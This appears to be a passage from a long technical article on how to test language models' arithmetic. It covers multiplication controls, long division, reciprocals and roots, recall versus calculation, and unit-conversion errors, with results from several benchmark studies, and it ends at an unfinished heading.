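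Training a finished model to follow a written method can also make it less accurate. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* reports training Qwen3-VL-30B and Qwen3-VL-235B on roughly 1,000 worked examples each of column multiplication, splitting by place value, and rounding with a correction. In 432 comparisons per model, the smaller model's answer changed from wrong to right once and from right to wrong 113 times. For the larger model, the counts were 4 and 117. Training on the general style of worked solutions, with no particular method, did similar harm. One recurring error was leaving out a partial product.

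### Control questions

Each control below takes away part of the work in 4729 × 386, so a tester can see which part the model fails at.

| Control | Example | Answer | What it takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit factor | 4729 × 6 | 28374 | Adding partial products |
| Many zeros | 4009 × 306 | 1226754 | Columns with more than one product |
| No carries | 2112 × 212 | 447744 | Carries |
| Partial products supplied | 28374 + 378320 + 1418700 | 1825394 | Forming the partial products |
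| Last two digits only | Last two digits of 4729 × 386 | 94 | Everything further left |
| Length only | Number of digits in 4729 × 386 | 7 | Exact digits |

Suppose a model fails the full product but multiplies correctly by one-digit factors. If it also fails when given the partial products to add, the addition is at fault, and the tester can go back to the addition controls. The sums in those controls need as many terms as the multiplication produces, since adding three numbers is harder than adding two. If the model adds the partial products correctly, it can do each part but fails to put them together. When the model answers without showing its working, combining the parts may be more than it can do in one attempt. When it shows its working, the tester should look for a partial product that is missing or in the wrong place.

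A wrong answer is sometimes enough to identify the mistake. In 4729 × 386, leaving out the partial product 4729 × 80 gives 1,447,074, and writing that product one place too far to the right gives 1,484,906. A program can compute all such variants for each question and check whether the model's answer matches one exactly, much as Bie and colleagues did with shifted sums.

Problems with zeros and problems without carries should be separate controls. In 4009 × 306, no column has more than one nonzero product, but there are still carries. In 2112 × 212, the middle columns combine three products each, but no column reaches 10. A model that fails 4009 × 306 has trouble even when it doesn't have to combine products within a column. A model that passes 4009 × 306 but fails 2112 × 212 probably can't combine them reliably.

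For wrong answers of the right length, the tester should also count errors by column, starting from the units. If both ends are mostly right and the middle is wrong, the model is probably estimating the size and working out the last digits without doing the full multiplication. Tokenization can obscure this pattern. A model that groups digits in threes from the left writes 1825394 as 182 · 539 · 4, so it must choose the first three digits at once, including one that is already hard to estimate. To compare models with different tokenizers, the tester should therefore count errors by token as well as by column.

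## Division, reciprocals and roots

The sum or product of two whole numbers has a finite number of digits, but the decimal form of a quotient often never ends. The reciprocal of a whole number (1 divided by that number) has a finite decimal only if the number has no prime factors other than 2 and 5. This is true of 14 of the 99 whole numbers from 2 to 100. For example, 1 ÷ 16 is exactly 0.0625, but the decimal for 1 ÷ 17 goes on forever. The square root of a whole number is either a whole number or a decimal that never ends or repeats. Questions at this level therefore have to state how many significant digits the answer needs.

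### Long division

To divide 1 by 17 on paper, one multiplies the remainder by ten, finds how many times 17 goes into the result, and subtracts to get the next remainder:

| Decimal place | Remainder × 10 | Digit written | 17 × digit | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 85 | 15 |
| 3 | 150 | 8 | 136 | 14 |
| 4 | 140 | 8 | 136 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | 2 | 34 | 6 |
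| 6 | 60 | 3 | 51 | 9 |
| 7 | 90 | 5 | 85 | 5 |
| 8 | 50 | 2 | 34 | 16 |

This gives 0.05882352 so far. After 16 decimal places the remainder is 1 again, so the block 0588235294117647 repeats. The seventh significant digit is 2, so the answer to six significant digits is 0.0588235.

Each digit depends on the remainder before it, so one wrong remainder makes the digits that follow wrong too. If a model writes 16 instead of 14 as the remainder in the third row, its answer becomes 0.058941176…, which is only 0.2% too large but wrong from the fourth decimal place on. The digits after the error, 941176…, come from a later part of the same repeating block. This points to a wrong remainder, since a single miswritten digit would leave the rest of the answer intact.

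Long division has one advantage for a language model, since it produces digits from left to right, the order in which the model writes. But with no working, the model can't write down the remainders, so it has to keep track of them internally or recover them from the digits already written. In 1/17, for example, the remainder after 0.0588 is 10,000 − 17 × 588 = 4, and the multiplication needed to find it grows with every digit. Ni similarly calls division the hardest elementary operation because it takes repeated estimation and multiplication, which are difficult to fit into a single pass through the model.

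#### Choosing the next digit

Long division combines copying, multiplication and subtraction with one new skill, choosing each quotient digit. Mohsenvand's system, in which a program shows a small model three cells of a calculation at a time, suggests that this skill adds little to what a model must learn. Of the 2,446 views the model had to learn, 400 cover a first estimate of the digit and nine cover lowering an estimate by one.

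The model estimates each digit of the quotient from the leading digits only. To divide 4,100 by 59, it starts with 410 and takes 41 ÷ 5, which gives an estimate of 8. Both 8 × 59 = 472 and 7 × 59 = 413 are larger than 410, so the digit is 6, leaving 410 − 354 = 56. If the divisor starts with 5 or more, the estimate is never too low and at most two too high. For other divisors, the model first multiplies both numbers by the same small factor, so 1 ÷ 17 becomes 5 ÷ 85.

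The system got all 50 test divisions right to ten decimal places and all 50 square roots right to six. As with multiplication, a program kept track of the position.

Deciding whether an estimate is too high requires comparing two numbers, which models can do badly. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) trained a small model on subtraction with two kinds of written steps, one that began by deciding which number was larger and one that needed no comparison. The model did much worse with the first kind. Most of its errors came from picking the wrong number as the larger, while the subtraction steps were correct.

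A model can also lose the ability to divide. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, two tiny models correctly solved 86.7% and 84.3% of 300 new divisions by a single digit. Further training accidentally returned to addition and subtraction. Accuracy on addition rose above 99%, but accuracy on division fell to 0% and 1.7%. A tester should therefore rerun the whole series on each new version of a model, even if scores on the lower levels have improved.

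### Reciprocals and roots by repeated improvement

Another way to find a reciprocal is to start with a rough estimate and improve it. If *x* is an estimate of 1/7, then *x*(2 − 7*x*) is usually a better one. Starting from 0.1:

| Estimate *x* | 7*x* | 2 − 7*x* | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.13 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 0.1417 |
| 0.1417 | 0.9919 | 1.0081 | 0.142848 |
| 0.142848 | 0.999934 | 1.000066 | 0.142857142 |

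The table rounds the last two estimates. The correct value is 0.142857142857…. Each step squares the gap between 7*x* and 1, from 0.3 to 0.09 to 0.0081, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles. The first estimate has to be between 0 and 2/7, or the method fails. Starting from 0.3 gives −0.03, and later estimates move further from the correct value.

This method tolerates mistakes better than long division. If a model writes 0.1317 instead of 0.1417, the next step gives about 0.14199, so the mistake adds roughly one extra step. But each step takes two multiplications, which get longer as the precision increases. For a short divisor such as 17, long division is usually less work.

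Square roots have a similar method. If an estimate *x* of √7 is too small, then 7 ÷ *x* is too large, so their average is a better estimate. If the first estimate is 2.5, then 7 ÷ 2.5 is 2.8, and the average is 2.65. Then 7 ÷ 2.65 is 2.641509, and the average is 2.645755. A third step gives 2.645751311067, which is wrong only in the twelfth decimal place. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* used this method in its training examples for square roots. Every step contains a division, so a tester should check whether the model can divide before attributing a failure to square roots.

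One can also find a root digit by digit. For √7, the first digit is 2, which leaves 7 − 4 = 3, or 300 after adding two zeros. Twice the root so far is 4. The next digit is the largest one that can be written after the 4 and multiplied by the resulting number without exceeding 300. That digit is 6, because 46 × 6 = 276 and 47 × 7 = 329. This leaves 24, or 2,400 with two more zeros. Twice 26 is 52, and 524 × 4 = 2,096, so the next digit is 4 and the root so far is 2.64. Twelve digits of √7 take more work than twelve digits of 1 ÷ 17 because the number being multiplied gains a digit at each step, from 46 to 524 to 5,285, while the divisor in 1 ÷ 17 is always 17.

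A wrong answer may show which method the model used. If it gives 2.645755 for √7, it probably started from 2.5, twice averaged its estimate x with 7/x, and stopped too soon. A scoring program can calculate the first few estimates from simple starting values and check whether the answer matches one of them.

### Multiplying back

Multiplication can check a quotient without a second division. For 1 ÷ 17 = 0.0588235, the check is 17 × 0.0588235 = 0.9999995. The product isn't exactly 1 because the quotient is rounded, so the check needs a tolerance. Rounding changes the quotient by at most half a unit in its last place, here 0.00000005, so the product can be off by at most 17 times that, or 0.00000085. The actual gap of 0.0000005 is within this limit. Changing the quotient's last digit to 6 gives a product of 1.0000012, and that gap of 0.0000012 exceeds the limit, so the check catches even an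 error of one in the last digit.

One can check a square root by squaring the answer. For the square root of 7, the answer 2.64575 has a square of 6.999993, which is within the tolerance of about 0.000026 (half a unit in the last place times twice the root). The square of 2.64576 is 7.000046, which is too far from 7.

In the written-working condition, a model can do this check itself, and the tester can look for it in the working. If the model multiplies back, finds too large a gap and gives the answer anyway, it has a problem beyond division. The tester can also set the multiplication as a separate question. A model that gets 17 × 0.0588235 right but 1 ÷ 17 wrong can multiply at the required precision, so it probably goes wrong in estimating digits or keeping track of remainders.

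### The BitTokens evaluation

Kreitner and colleagues ran the broadest test of this level and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, together with BitTokens, a way to store any number in a single token. They gave eight models 500 questions on each of nine tasks. Three tasks involved comparing numbers: finding the largest or smallest in a list, sorting a list, and choosing the interval that contains a number. The other six were addition with subtraction, multiplication, division, powers with roots, means, and standard deviations. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

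Most models got nearly all the comparison questions right. The exact-match scores on the four tasks closest to the levels covered so far were much more varied:

| Model | Reasoning | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Powers and roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% | 91.4% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Maximal | 89.4% | 87.2% | 45.4% | 13.4% |
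| DeepSeek V3.1 | Maximal | 92.4% | 63.6% | 54.0% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | None | 74.6% | 20.2% | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | Maximal | 92.0% | 64.2% | 47.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | None | 64.4% | 18.2% | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% | 48.0% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Maximal | 84.0% | 27.8% | 31.6% | 5.6% |
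| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 72.2% | 13.6% | 17.4% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2 | None | 70.2% | 23.2% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None | 50.0% | 15.6% | 13.6% | 2.8% |

GPT-5 gained 22 percentage points on addition from more reasoning and 85 on division. It also used far more tokens on division. These are the average numbers of tokens per question at maximal reasoning:

| Model | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Powers and roots |
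|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,779 | 8,749 | 16,165 | 28,086 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3,084 | 13,698 | 15,390 | 20,149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4,761 | 11,901 | 11,462 | 8,748 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5,515 | 6,921 | 9,079 | 9,459 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3,899 | 5,789 | 8,161 | 9,889 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 708 | 1,820 | 3,133 | 2,815 |

Long reasoning alone doesn't ensure accuracy, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash used nearly as many tokens per division as GPT-5 but got only about a third as many right.

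The prompt told the models not to use a calculator, Python or any other tool. Kreitner and colleagues found that the reasoning looked like calculation by hand and was often wrong. But they couldn't rule out unseen tool use in models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, so they treat those scores as an upper bound.

#### What the division score measures

The division scores are harder to compare with the others because of how the questions were drawn. Kreitner and colleagues first chose the quotient and the divisor, then multiplied them to get the dividend. For example, 69.5 and 59 give the question 4100.5 ÷ 59, which comes to exactly 69.5. The task therefore tests the steps of division but includes few of the non-terminating decimals typical of this level. A tester can include them by drawing the dividend and divisor and then calculating the quotient.

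Building each division from two chosen numbers also makes the answers shorter. Multiplying two numbers with nine significant digits each gives 17 or 18 digits, which the test rounds to 15, while a division built from the same two numbers has a nine-digit answer. This may be why both Gemini models scored slightly higher on division than on multiplication at both settings, so that result is weak evidence against Ni's view that division is harder.

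Log-sMAPE gives partial credit for close answers, so the average scores, with exact matches removed, can be used to estimate how many digits the wrong answers got right. Wrong quotients agreed with the correct ones to about four to six significant digits for models with minimal or no reasoning, and to about nine for GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b at maximal reasoning. A user who needs three digits would notice only some of the errors in the first group and very few in the second.

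An experiment with small models in the same paper suggests that the hard part of division is finding the reciprocal. Kreitner and colleagues trained a model with 117 million parameters on division, using BitTokens that contained both the number and its reciprocal. It scored 0.995 on log-sMAPE, but only 0.351 when they removed the reciprocal. With the reciprocal supplied, 638 ÷ 47 becomes 638 × 0.0212766, an ordinary multiplication, which the model could evidently learn.

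#### Powers and roots need separate scores

The last column of the scores mixes whole-number powers with roots, and some exponents are negative, which also requires taking a reciprocal. GPT-5's 46.8% therefore doesn't show how well it takes roots. If half the questions were roots, for example, it could have got 90% of the powers and about 4% of the roots right, or the reverse.

The two operations also affect errors differently. Taking a square root halves a small relative error in the number, while raising a number to the 53rd power makes the error about 53 times as large. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of a medical calculation benchmark, gives an example from GLM-4.7 without tools. The model calculated 0.9938⁵³ as 0.724583, but the correct value is 0.7192, so only the first of the model's six digits is right. Rounding 0.9938 to 0.994 first would cause an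 error of similar size, giving 0.7269.

Few studies test roots on their own. *Number Cookbook* leaves them out, and Mohsenvand tests 50 roots on only one specially trained system. The models in the BitTokens tables all date from 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how well current models divide or take roots.

### Very long answers

Models asked for hundreds of digits may also get stuck repeating themselves. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 100 questions on each of seven tasks, including long division, digit-by-digit square roots, and roots found by repeatedly improving an estimate, with up to 500 digits of precision. Models were prompted to write out every step. An answer counted as a numerical loop if a repeated block of digits ran for more than 500 tokens.

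Over the whole benchmark, 26.4% of Qwen3-32B's answers and 29.9% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's contained numerical loops. The rates were 4.4% for Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking on and 5.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Duan and colleagues attribute these loops mainly to the arithmetic tasks. Those tasks made up 300 of the 700 questions, so their loop rate was probably about twice as high. They don't give separate rates for division and roots. Sampling more randomly reduced the loops but didn't eliminate them.

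When a correct answer repeats, as the decimals of 1 ÷ 7 repeat 142857 forever, it can be hard to tell whether the model is stuck in a loop. The tester should ask for a fixed number of digits and check whether the model stops there. Short repeating blocks also make a long answer easier than it looks. In 1 ÷ 37 = 0.027027…, a model that has found the first block only has to copy it. The block in 1 ÷ 47 is 46 digits long, so even a 40-digit answer requires calculation throughout.

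### Numberland

*Large Language Models in Numberland* (Rahman, 2025) includes several reciprocals of primes in its test because models often lose precision on them. The test has four sets of 25 problems: basic operations, advanced operations such as powers and logarithms, checking whether numbers are prime, and the 24 game, in which a player makes 24 from four given numbers. Rahman ran the test three times on each of five models around New Year 2025. Overall, o1 scored 90%, o1-mini 76%, and Claude, Gemini 1.5 and Microsoft Copilot between 58% and 63%.

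On the basic set, which contains the reciprocals, every model scored at least 86%. On the advanced set, the two OpenAI models scored above 80% and the other three scored between 53% and 64%. The models had particular trouble with fractional powers such as 400^0.23. On the 24 game, o1 scored 73% and every other model scored below 50%.

Rahman doesn't report a separate score for reciprocals, but says that the mistakes in the basic set were mainly losses of precision in decimals. The scoring would have hidden many such losses. The prompt asked for three digits after the decimal point, and an answer counted as right if the first two matched. For 1 ÷ 13 = 0.076923…, answers of 0.071 and 0.079 would both pass. Another question is 1 ÷ (11 × 101 × 73 × 137), which equals 1 ÷ 11,111,111, or about 0.00000009. To three decimal places that is 0.000, so a model could pass by answering zero. Asking for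 significant digits avoids both problems.

One question that exposes lost precision well is (1/13 − 1/11) × 999,999, which equals exactly −13,986. A model that first rounds the reciprocals to 0.077 and 0.091 gets about −14,000. A model can avoid this rounding by dividing 999,999 by 13 and by 11 and subtracting the results, and Rahman found that models often simplified problems in this way. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model can calculate precise reciprocals. Rahman used the models' ordinary web apps, where a model may be able to run code, so the scores don't clearly belong to either the written-working or the tool-use condition.

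### Recall or calculation?

A model may have memorised famous values such as 1 ÷ 7 or √2, so giving them correctly doesn't show that it can divide or take roots. Memorised values can still be useful in practice. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) found that memorised values of square roots were a crucial part of the solutions written by Minerva, a model trained for mathematics.

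Using longer numbers makes it somewhat less likely that a model saw the problem in training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched a model family's public post-training data for the sums in its own test. It found 76 of 98 two-digit sums, one of 98 four-digit sums (9999 + 1) and no six-digit sums. The search didn't cover the much larger pretraining data, so it probably missed some sums the model had seen. There are only 90 two-digit whole numbers, and a model may well have seen all their reciprocals.

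Rahman's prime-number questions show how to test for recall more directly. Primes of the form 2ᵖ − 1, called Mersenne primes, are famous, and the models recognised them however large they were. But they often called 2²⁷ − 1 and similar numbers prime as well, although 2²⁷ − 1 is divisible by 7. A test with only the real Mersenne primes would have made the models look good at checking primes. Each famous question therefore needs a similar but less familiar partner with a different answer:

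| Comparison | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect square and neighbour | √5329 = 73 | √5331 = 73.0137 |
| Famous and obscure reciprocal | 1 ÷ 81 = 0.0123456790123 | 1 ÷ 83 = 0.0120481927711 |
| Three and twelve digits | 1 ÷ 47 = 0.0213 | 1 ÷ 47 = 0.0212765957447 |
| Same value in another form | 1 ÷ 83 = 0.0120482 | 3 ÷ 249 = 0.0120482 |
| Reciprocal supplied | 638 × 0.0212766 = 13.5745 | 638 ÷ 47 = 13.5745 |

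The square root of 5329 is easier to find than that of 5331, even for a model that has never seen either, because the answer is short. 5329 lies between 70² and 75² and ends in 9, so if its root is a whole number, it must be 73. The tester should therefore ask for √5331 twice, to two significant digits and to six. If the model gets 73 but not 73.0137, it can estimate the root but not calculate the later digits. If it gets √5329 right but √5331 wrong even to two digits, it has probably memorised the perfect square.

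The reciprocals of 81 and 83 make a fairer pair, since the divisors are equally long and neither decimal terminates. If a model gives twelve correct digits for 1 ÷ 81 but only three or four for 1 ÷ 83, it probably recalled the first answer. If it gets both right, the tester should move on to reciprocals of random four-digit numbers, which are much less likely to be in the training data. If it gets only the first three digits of those right, it is probably estimating. Questions that ask for only three digits can't distinguish such a model from one that divides exactly.

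Rewriting 1 ÷ 83 as 3 ÷ 249 changes how the question looks but not its answer. A model that gets 1 ÷ 83 right and 3 ÷ 249 wrong may be relying on the familiar form. Getting both right is less informative, because the model may simplify 3 ÷ 249 to 1 ÷ 83 and then recall the answer.

These gaps may be smaller when the model can write out its working. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and worse when the correct answer was improbable text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that five older models were much more accurate on common versions of some tasks than on rare ones, but that o1, an early reasoning model, showed little difference. However, o1 was less accurate at decoding ciphers when the solutions were less probable sentences. A tester looking for recall should therefore run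 the pairs first without written working, then with it.

Few reciprocals and roots are famous, so these comparisons can detect only large gaps. With 25 famous questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Adding thousands of obscure questions won't narrow that margin, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of famous ones.

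## Powers of ten and unit conversion

Multiplying a number by a power of ten changes its size but not its significant digits. If the right answer is 36.3 and a model gives 3,630, the significant digits are correct and the answer is too large by a factor of exactly 100. A calculation error would almost always change a digit. There are 900 three-digit combinations that don't start with zero, so a random wrong answer would have the digits 363 about once in 900 times. An error by an exact power of ten therefore suggests that the model calculated correctly but misplaced the decimal point or mishandled a unit.

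### Recent results

Mistral Small 4 gave that wrong answer in a test that Atta-Duncan describes in *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026). The task was to find the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The model multiplied 11 by 330, wrote 3,630 centimetres, and answered 3,630 metres.

Atta-Duncan generated 3,600 word problems and rewrote them so that only the form of the numbers changed. In 1,000 of the rewrites, the problem stated its quantities in a smaller unit but still asked for the answer in the original one. The models could write out working, and Atta-Duncan mentions no tools. These are the scores on the same 1,000 problems with and without the change of unit:

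| Model | Original unit | Smaller unit | Median reply to the smaller-unit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.5% | 99.8% | 168 tokens |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.3% | 99.7% | 197 tokens |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 97.1% | 53 tokens |
| Mistral Small 4 | 98.0% | 69.9% | 11 tokens |

Of Mistral's 301 errors on the rewritten problems, 265 were wrong by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. This may be because Mistral usually converted units without writing anything down, whereas the Qwen models wrote out steps. Mistral's typical reply was eleven tokens, barely enough for the answer line. A comparison of four models can't establish the cause, but a tester could check it by asking Mistral to show its working. Mistral's accuracy also varied by type of problem, with 98.0% right when it had to add two volumes but only 44.3% when it had to multiply a length by a number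 of pieces.

A person might notice that 11 boards can't stretch for 3.6 kilometres, but small models may be poor at spotting such implausible sizes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), individual models estimated unknown quantities to the right order of magnitude on only 12% to 34% of questions, and their estimates tended towards middling sizes.

Stronger models seem to make few unit errors. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering problems, reports almost none in 137 wrong answers from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-20b at their default settings. Because the sample contains only wrong answers, it doesn't measure how often the models convert units correctly, but it suggests that a test for a current leading model needs harder conversions than centimetres to metres.

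### Scientific notation, zeros and prefixes

Scientific notation writes a number as a value from 1 up to 10, multiplied by a power of ten. For example, 48,200 is 4.82 × 10⁴ and 0.000482 is 4.82 × 10⁻⁴. The exponent counts the places the decimal point moves, not the number of zeros, so 48,200 has an exponent of 4 even though it has two zeros. Counting zeros instead can make an answer wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. Dropping the minus sign from 4.82 × 10⁻⁴ gives 4.82 × 10⁴, which is 100 million times too large.

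Products in scientific notation often need a final adjustment to bring the coefficient below 10. For example, (6 × 10⁵) × (7 × 10⁻²) is 42 × 10³, or 4.2 × 10⁴. A model that moves the decimal point without raising the exponent writes 4.2 × 10³, a tenth of the right answer.

Rounding can change the exponent as well. Rounded to three significant digits, 9,996 becomes 1.00 × 10⁴, but a model that keeps the old exponent writes 1.00 × 10³. Zeros before the first non-zero digit are not significant, so 0.00500 has three significant digits. Zeros at the end of a whole number are ambiguous, since 4,700 could have two, three or four significant digits. Scientific notation removes the ambiguity, as in 4.70 × 10³, which has three, so questions that test rounding should ask for it.

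Prefixes are another way of writing powers of ten. Milli means a thousandth, micro a millionth, kilo a thousand and mega a million. Most neighbouring prefixes differ by a factor of 1,000, so an answer that is wrong by exactly that factor may have the wrong prefix. For example, a dose of 250 micrograms is 0.25 milligrams, and a model that confuses the two prefixes and writes 250 milligrams gives a dose 1,000 times too large. Capital letters also matter, because mW is a milliwatt and MW is a megawatt, which is a billion times as much.

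Languages also group large numbers differently: English has a new word for every three digits (thousand, million, billion), while Chinese has one for every four. In *NUMCoT*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to write numbers as words without showing its working, and it got 98.3% right in English but 68.0% in Chinese. A typical mistake in their tests was to read a digit in the hundred-millions place as billions. In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (2025), models correctly translated about 82% of numbers with large units from English to Chinese and 78% in the other direction.

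#### Reading and comparing

In 2024, the leading models did badly on scientific notation in *Number Cookbook*, which didn't let them write out steps. Atta-Duncan's 2026 results are much better, though the test was easier because the models could write out steps and the numbers had three significant digits. The models added large volumes in scientific notation and scored between 88.6% and 99.6%. Only two of 5,000 replies were wrong by a power of ten, and most of the other failures were replies cut off by the token limit.

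The scoring program made this result easy to miss because it accepted 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10^4, although the prompt had asked only for a number. Under that rule, scores ranged from 0.5% to 34.7%.

Language models compare two numbers less accurately when the numbers are written in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. With one solved example and no working, GPT-4.1 got 94.2% right. Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got between 50% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

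The smaller models' internal states contained the information needed for the comparison, since a simple classifier reading them picked the larger number at least 93.5% of the time. Two of the models almost always chose the second number regardless of the values, so a test should put the larger number first half the time. It should also include negative exponents, which Yuchi and colleagues left out.

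Models have similar trouble with units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested small and medium-sized Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on comparisons such as 110 cm against 1.2 m. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close. The models seemed to rely on two clues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, instead of converting both lengths to the same unit. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, these clues accounted for 76% of the variation in the model's preference, while the true ratio of the lengths accounted for 2%.

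A model can correctly answer that 3 km is longer than 2 m without converting anything, because 3 km has both the larger number and the larger unit. A comparison question should therefore use quantities that are close in size and pair the larger number with the smaller unit, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m.

### The four parts of a conversion

Converting 65 miles per hour into metres per second involves four parts:

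1. **Recalling the factors.** A mile is 1,609.344 metres and an hour is 3,600 seconds.
2. **Choosing the direction.** The number of metres is larger than the number of miles, so one multiplies by 1,609.344. A car covers less distance in a second than in an hour, so one divides by 3,600.
3. **Calculating.** 65 × 1,609.344 is 104,607.36, and dividing by 3,600 gives the digits 2906 after rounding.
4. **Placing the decimal point.** The answer is 29.06, not 2.906 or 290.6.

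Dividing the wrong answer by the right one often shows which part failed:

| Wrong answer | Failed part | What happened | Wrong ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.44 | Factor | Used 1,852 metres, which is a nautical mile | 1.151 |
| 1,743 | Factor | Counted 60 seconds in an hour | 60 |
| 0.00001122 | Direction | Divided by 1,609.344 | 1 ÷ 1,609.344² |
| 28.06 | Calculation | Got one digit wrong | 0.966 |
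| 290.6 | Decimal point | Put it one place too far right | 10 |

The same reasoning works for any conversion that multiplies by a factor *f*. The ratio of the model's answer to the right answer is 1 ÷ *f* if the model skips the conversion, *f* if it converts twice, and 1 ÷ *f*² if it divides instead of multiplying. For 2.5 hours in minutes, *f* is 60 and the right answer is 150. Skipping the conversion gives 2.5, converting twice gives 9,000, and dividing gives 0.0417. A program can check each answer against these ratios, allowing for rounding.

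Metric units make a skipped conversion hard to tell from a misplaced decimal point because *f* is a power of ten. Mistral's 3,630 metres could come from a skipped conversion or from a decimal point two places off, and only its working shows that it skipped the conversion. Hours and minutes, or feet and inches, avoid the problem. Skipping a conversion from feet to inches makes the answer 12 times too small, while misplacing the decimal point makes it wrong by a power of ten.

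Recording the number and the unit separately also helps, as *TPS-CalcBench* (2026) does for engineering calculations. In the boards problem, "3,630 centimetres" is the right length in the wrong unit, while "3,630 metres" is the wrong length. Broad error categories can hide such differences. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of everyday calculations, puts unit and rounding errors in one category. Its example is an answer of 0.003839 newtons instead of 0.003827, a difference of about 0.3%, which looks much more like rounding than a failed conversion.

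#### Code fixes the calculation, not the conversion

Medical calculations offer some evidence that these parts fail separately. Doctors often have to convert laboratory values before using a formula, and a model may, for example, treat 134 micromoles per litre as 134 milligrams per decilitre. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 940 medical problems under several conditions and had another language model label the errors:

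| Condition | Unit errors | Arithmetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Written working | 204 | 426 |
| Written working with one solved example | 82 | 455 |
| Code | 181 | 91 |
| Formulas supplied | 107 | 318 |
| Formulas supplied and code | 83 | 74 |

Running code removed most of the arithmetic errors but few of the unit errors, because code calculates accurately even when the conversion factor is wrong. Supplying the formulas, or an example that used the same formula, cut unit errors by roughly half or more. The counts are approximate because they depend on a model's judgment, and one reply could have several errors.

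*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* also found that supplying formulas raised scores substantially. GLM-4.6V's score rose from 51.9% to 81.5%, and GLM-4.7's rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a smaller sample. Both models could run Python. Most of the gain probably came from the formulas themselves, because the prompts listed the expected units but didn't explain how to convert them.

The audit also found conversion errors in the benchmark's code. One calculator multiplied where it should have divided. Another used 548.66 instead of 584.66 as the molecular weight of bilirubin, which changes the result by about 6%. Converting each answer back to the original unit would catch the first mistake only if the code for the reverse conversion was written separately, and the second only if the molecular weight came from a separate source.

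### Areas, volumes and temperatures

A metre is 100 centimetres, so a square metre is 100 × 100 = 10,000 square centimetres, and 3 m² is 30,000 cm². A model that uses the factor for length answers 300, which is 100 times too small. For volumes the factor is 100³, so 3 m³ is 3,000,000 cm³. The cause of this kind of error is easier to see with feet and inches. Three square feet are 432 square inches, and an answer of 36 shows that the model multiplied by 12 only once.

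Temperature scales start from different zeros, so a factor alone can't convert them. Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and then adding 32, so 25 °C is 77 °F. A model that leaves out the 32 answers 45. This mistake always gives an answer 32 too low, but the ratio of the wrong answer to the right one changes with the temperature. A model that adds 32 before multiplying answers 102.6, and this mistake always gives an answer 25.6 too high. For these questions, the tester should therefore look at differences instead of ratios.

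Converting a temperature reading from Celsius to Fahrenheit requires multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, but converting a change in temperature requires only the multiplication. A rise of 10 °C is a rise of 18 °F, and a model that answers 50 has applied the formula for a reading. Asking a model to convert both a reading of 10 °C and a rise of 10 °C shows whether it can tell them apart.

### Familiar and unfamiliar conversions

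Conversions between common units appear often on the web, so a model may recall an answer instead of calculating it. *Embers of Autoregression* tested this in 2023 by comparing the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula, 9/5 × *x* + 32, with an equally simple formula that has no common use, 7/5 × *x* + 31. When GPT-4 answered without writing out its steps, it got 33% right with the familiar formula and none with the other.

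The familiar formula might have had an advantage because its answers were more common numbers, so the researchers ran a second version in which both formulas led to the same answers. GPT-4 scored 44% with the familiar formula and 0% with the other, and the older GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%. The answers therefore don't explain the gap.

In 2024, the same researchers gave both formulas to o1-preview, which could use hidden reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* reports that the model scored similarly on the two and used almost the same number of reasoning tokens. Both formulas may just have been too easy. The researchers did not try harder formulas, but when they made two other tasks harder, sorting words and decoding ciphers, the gap between common and rare versions came back.

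#### Numbers that are common in training text

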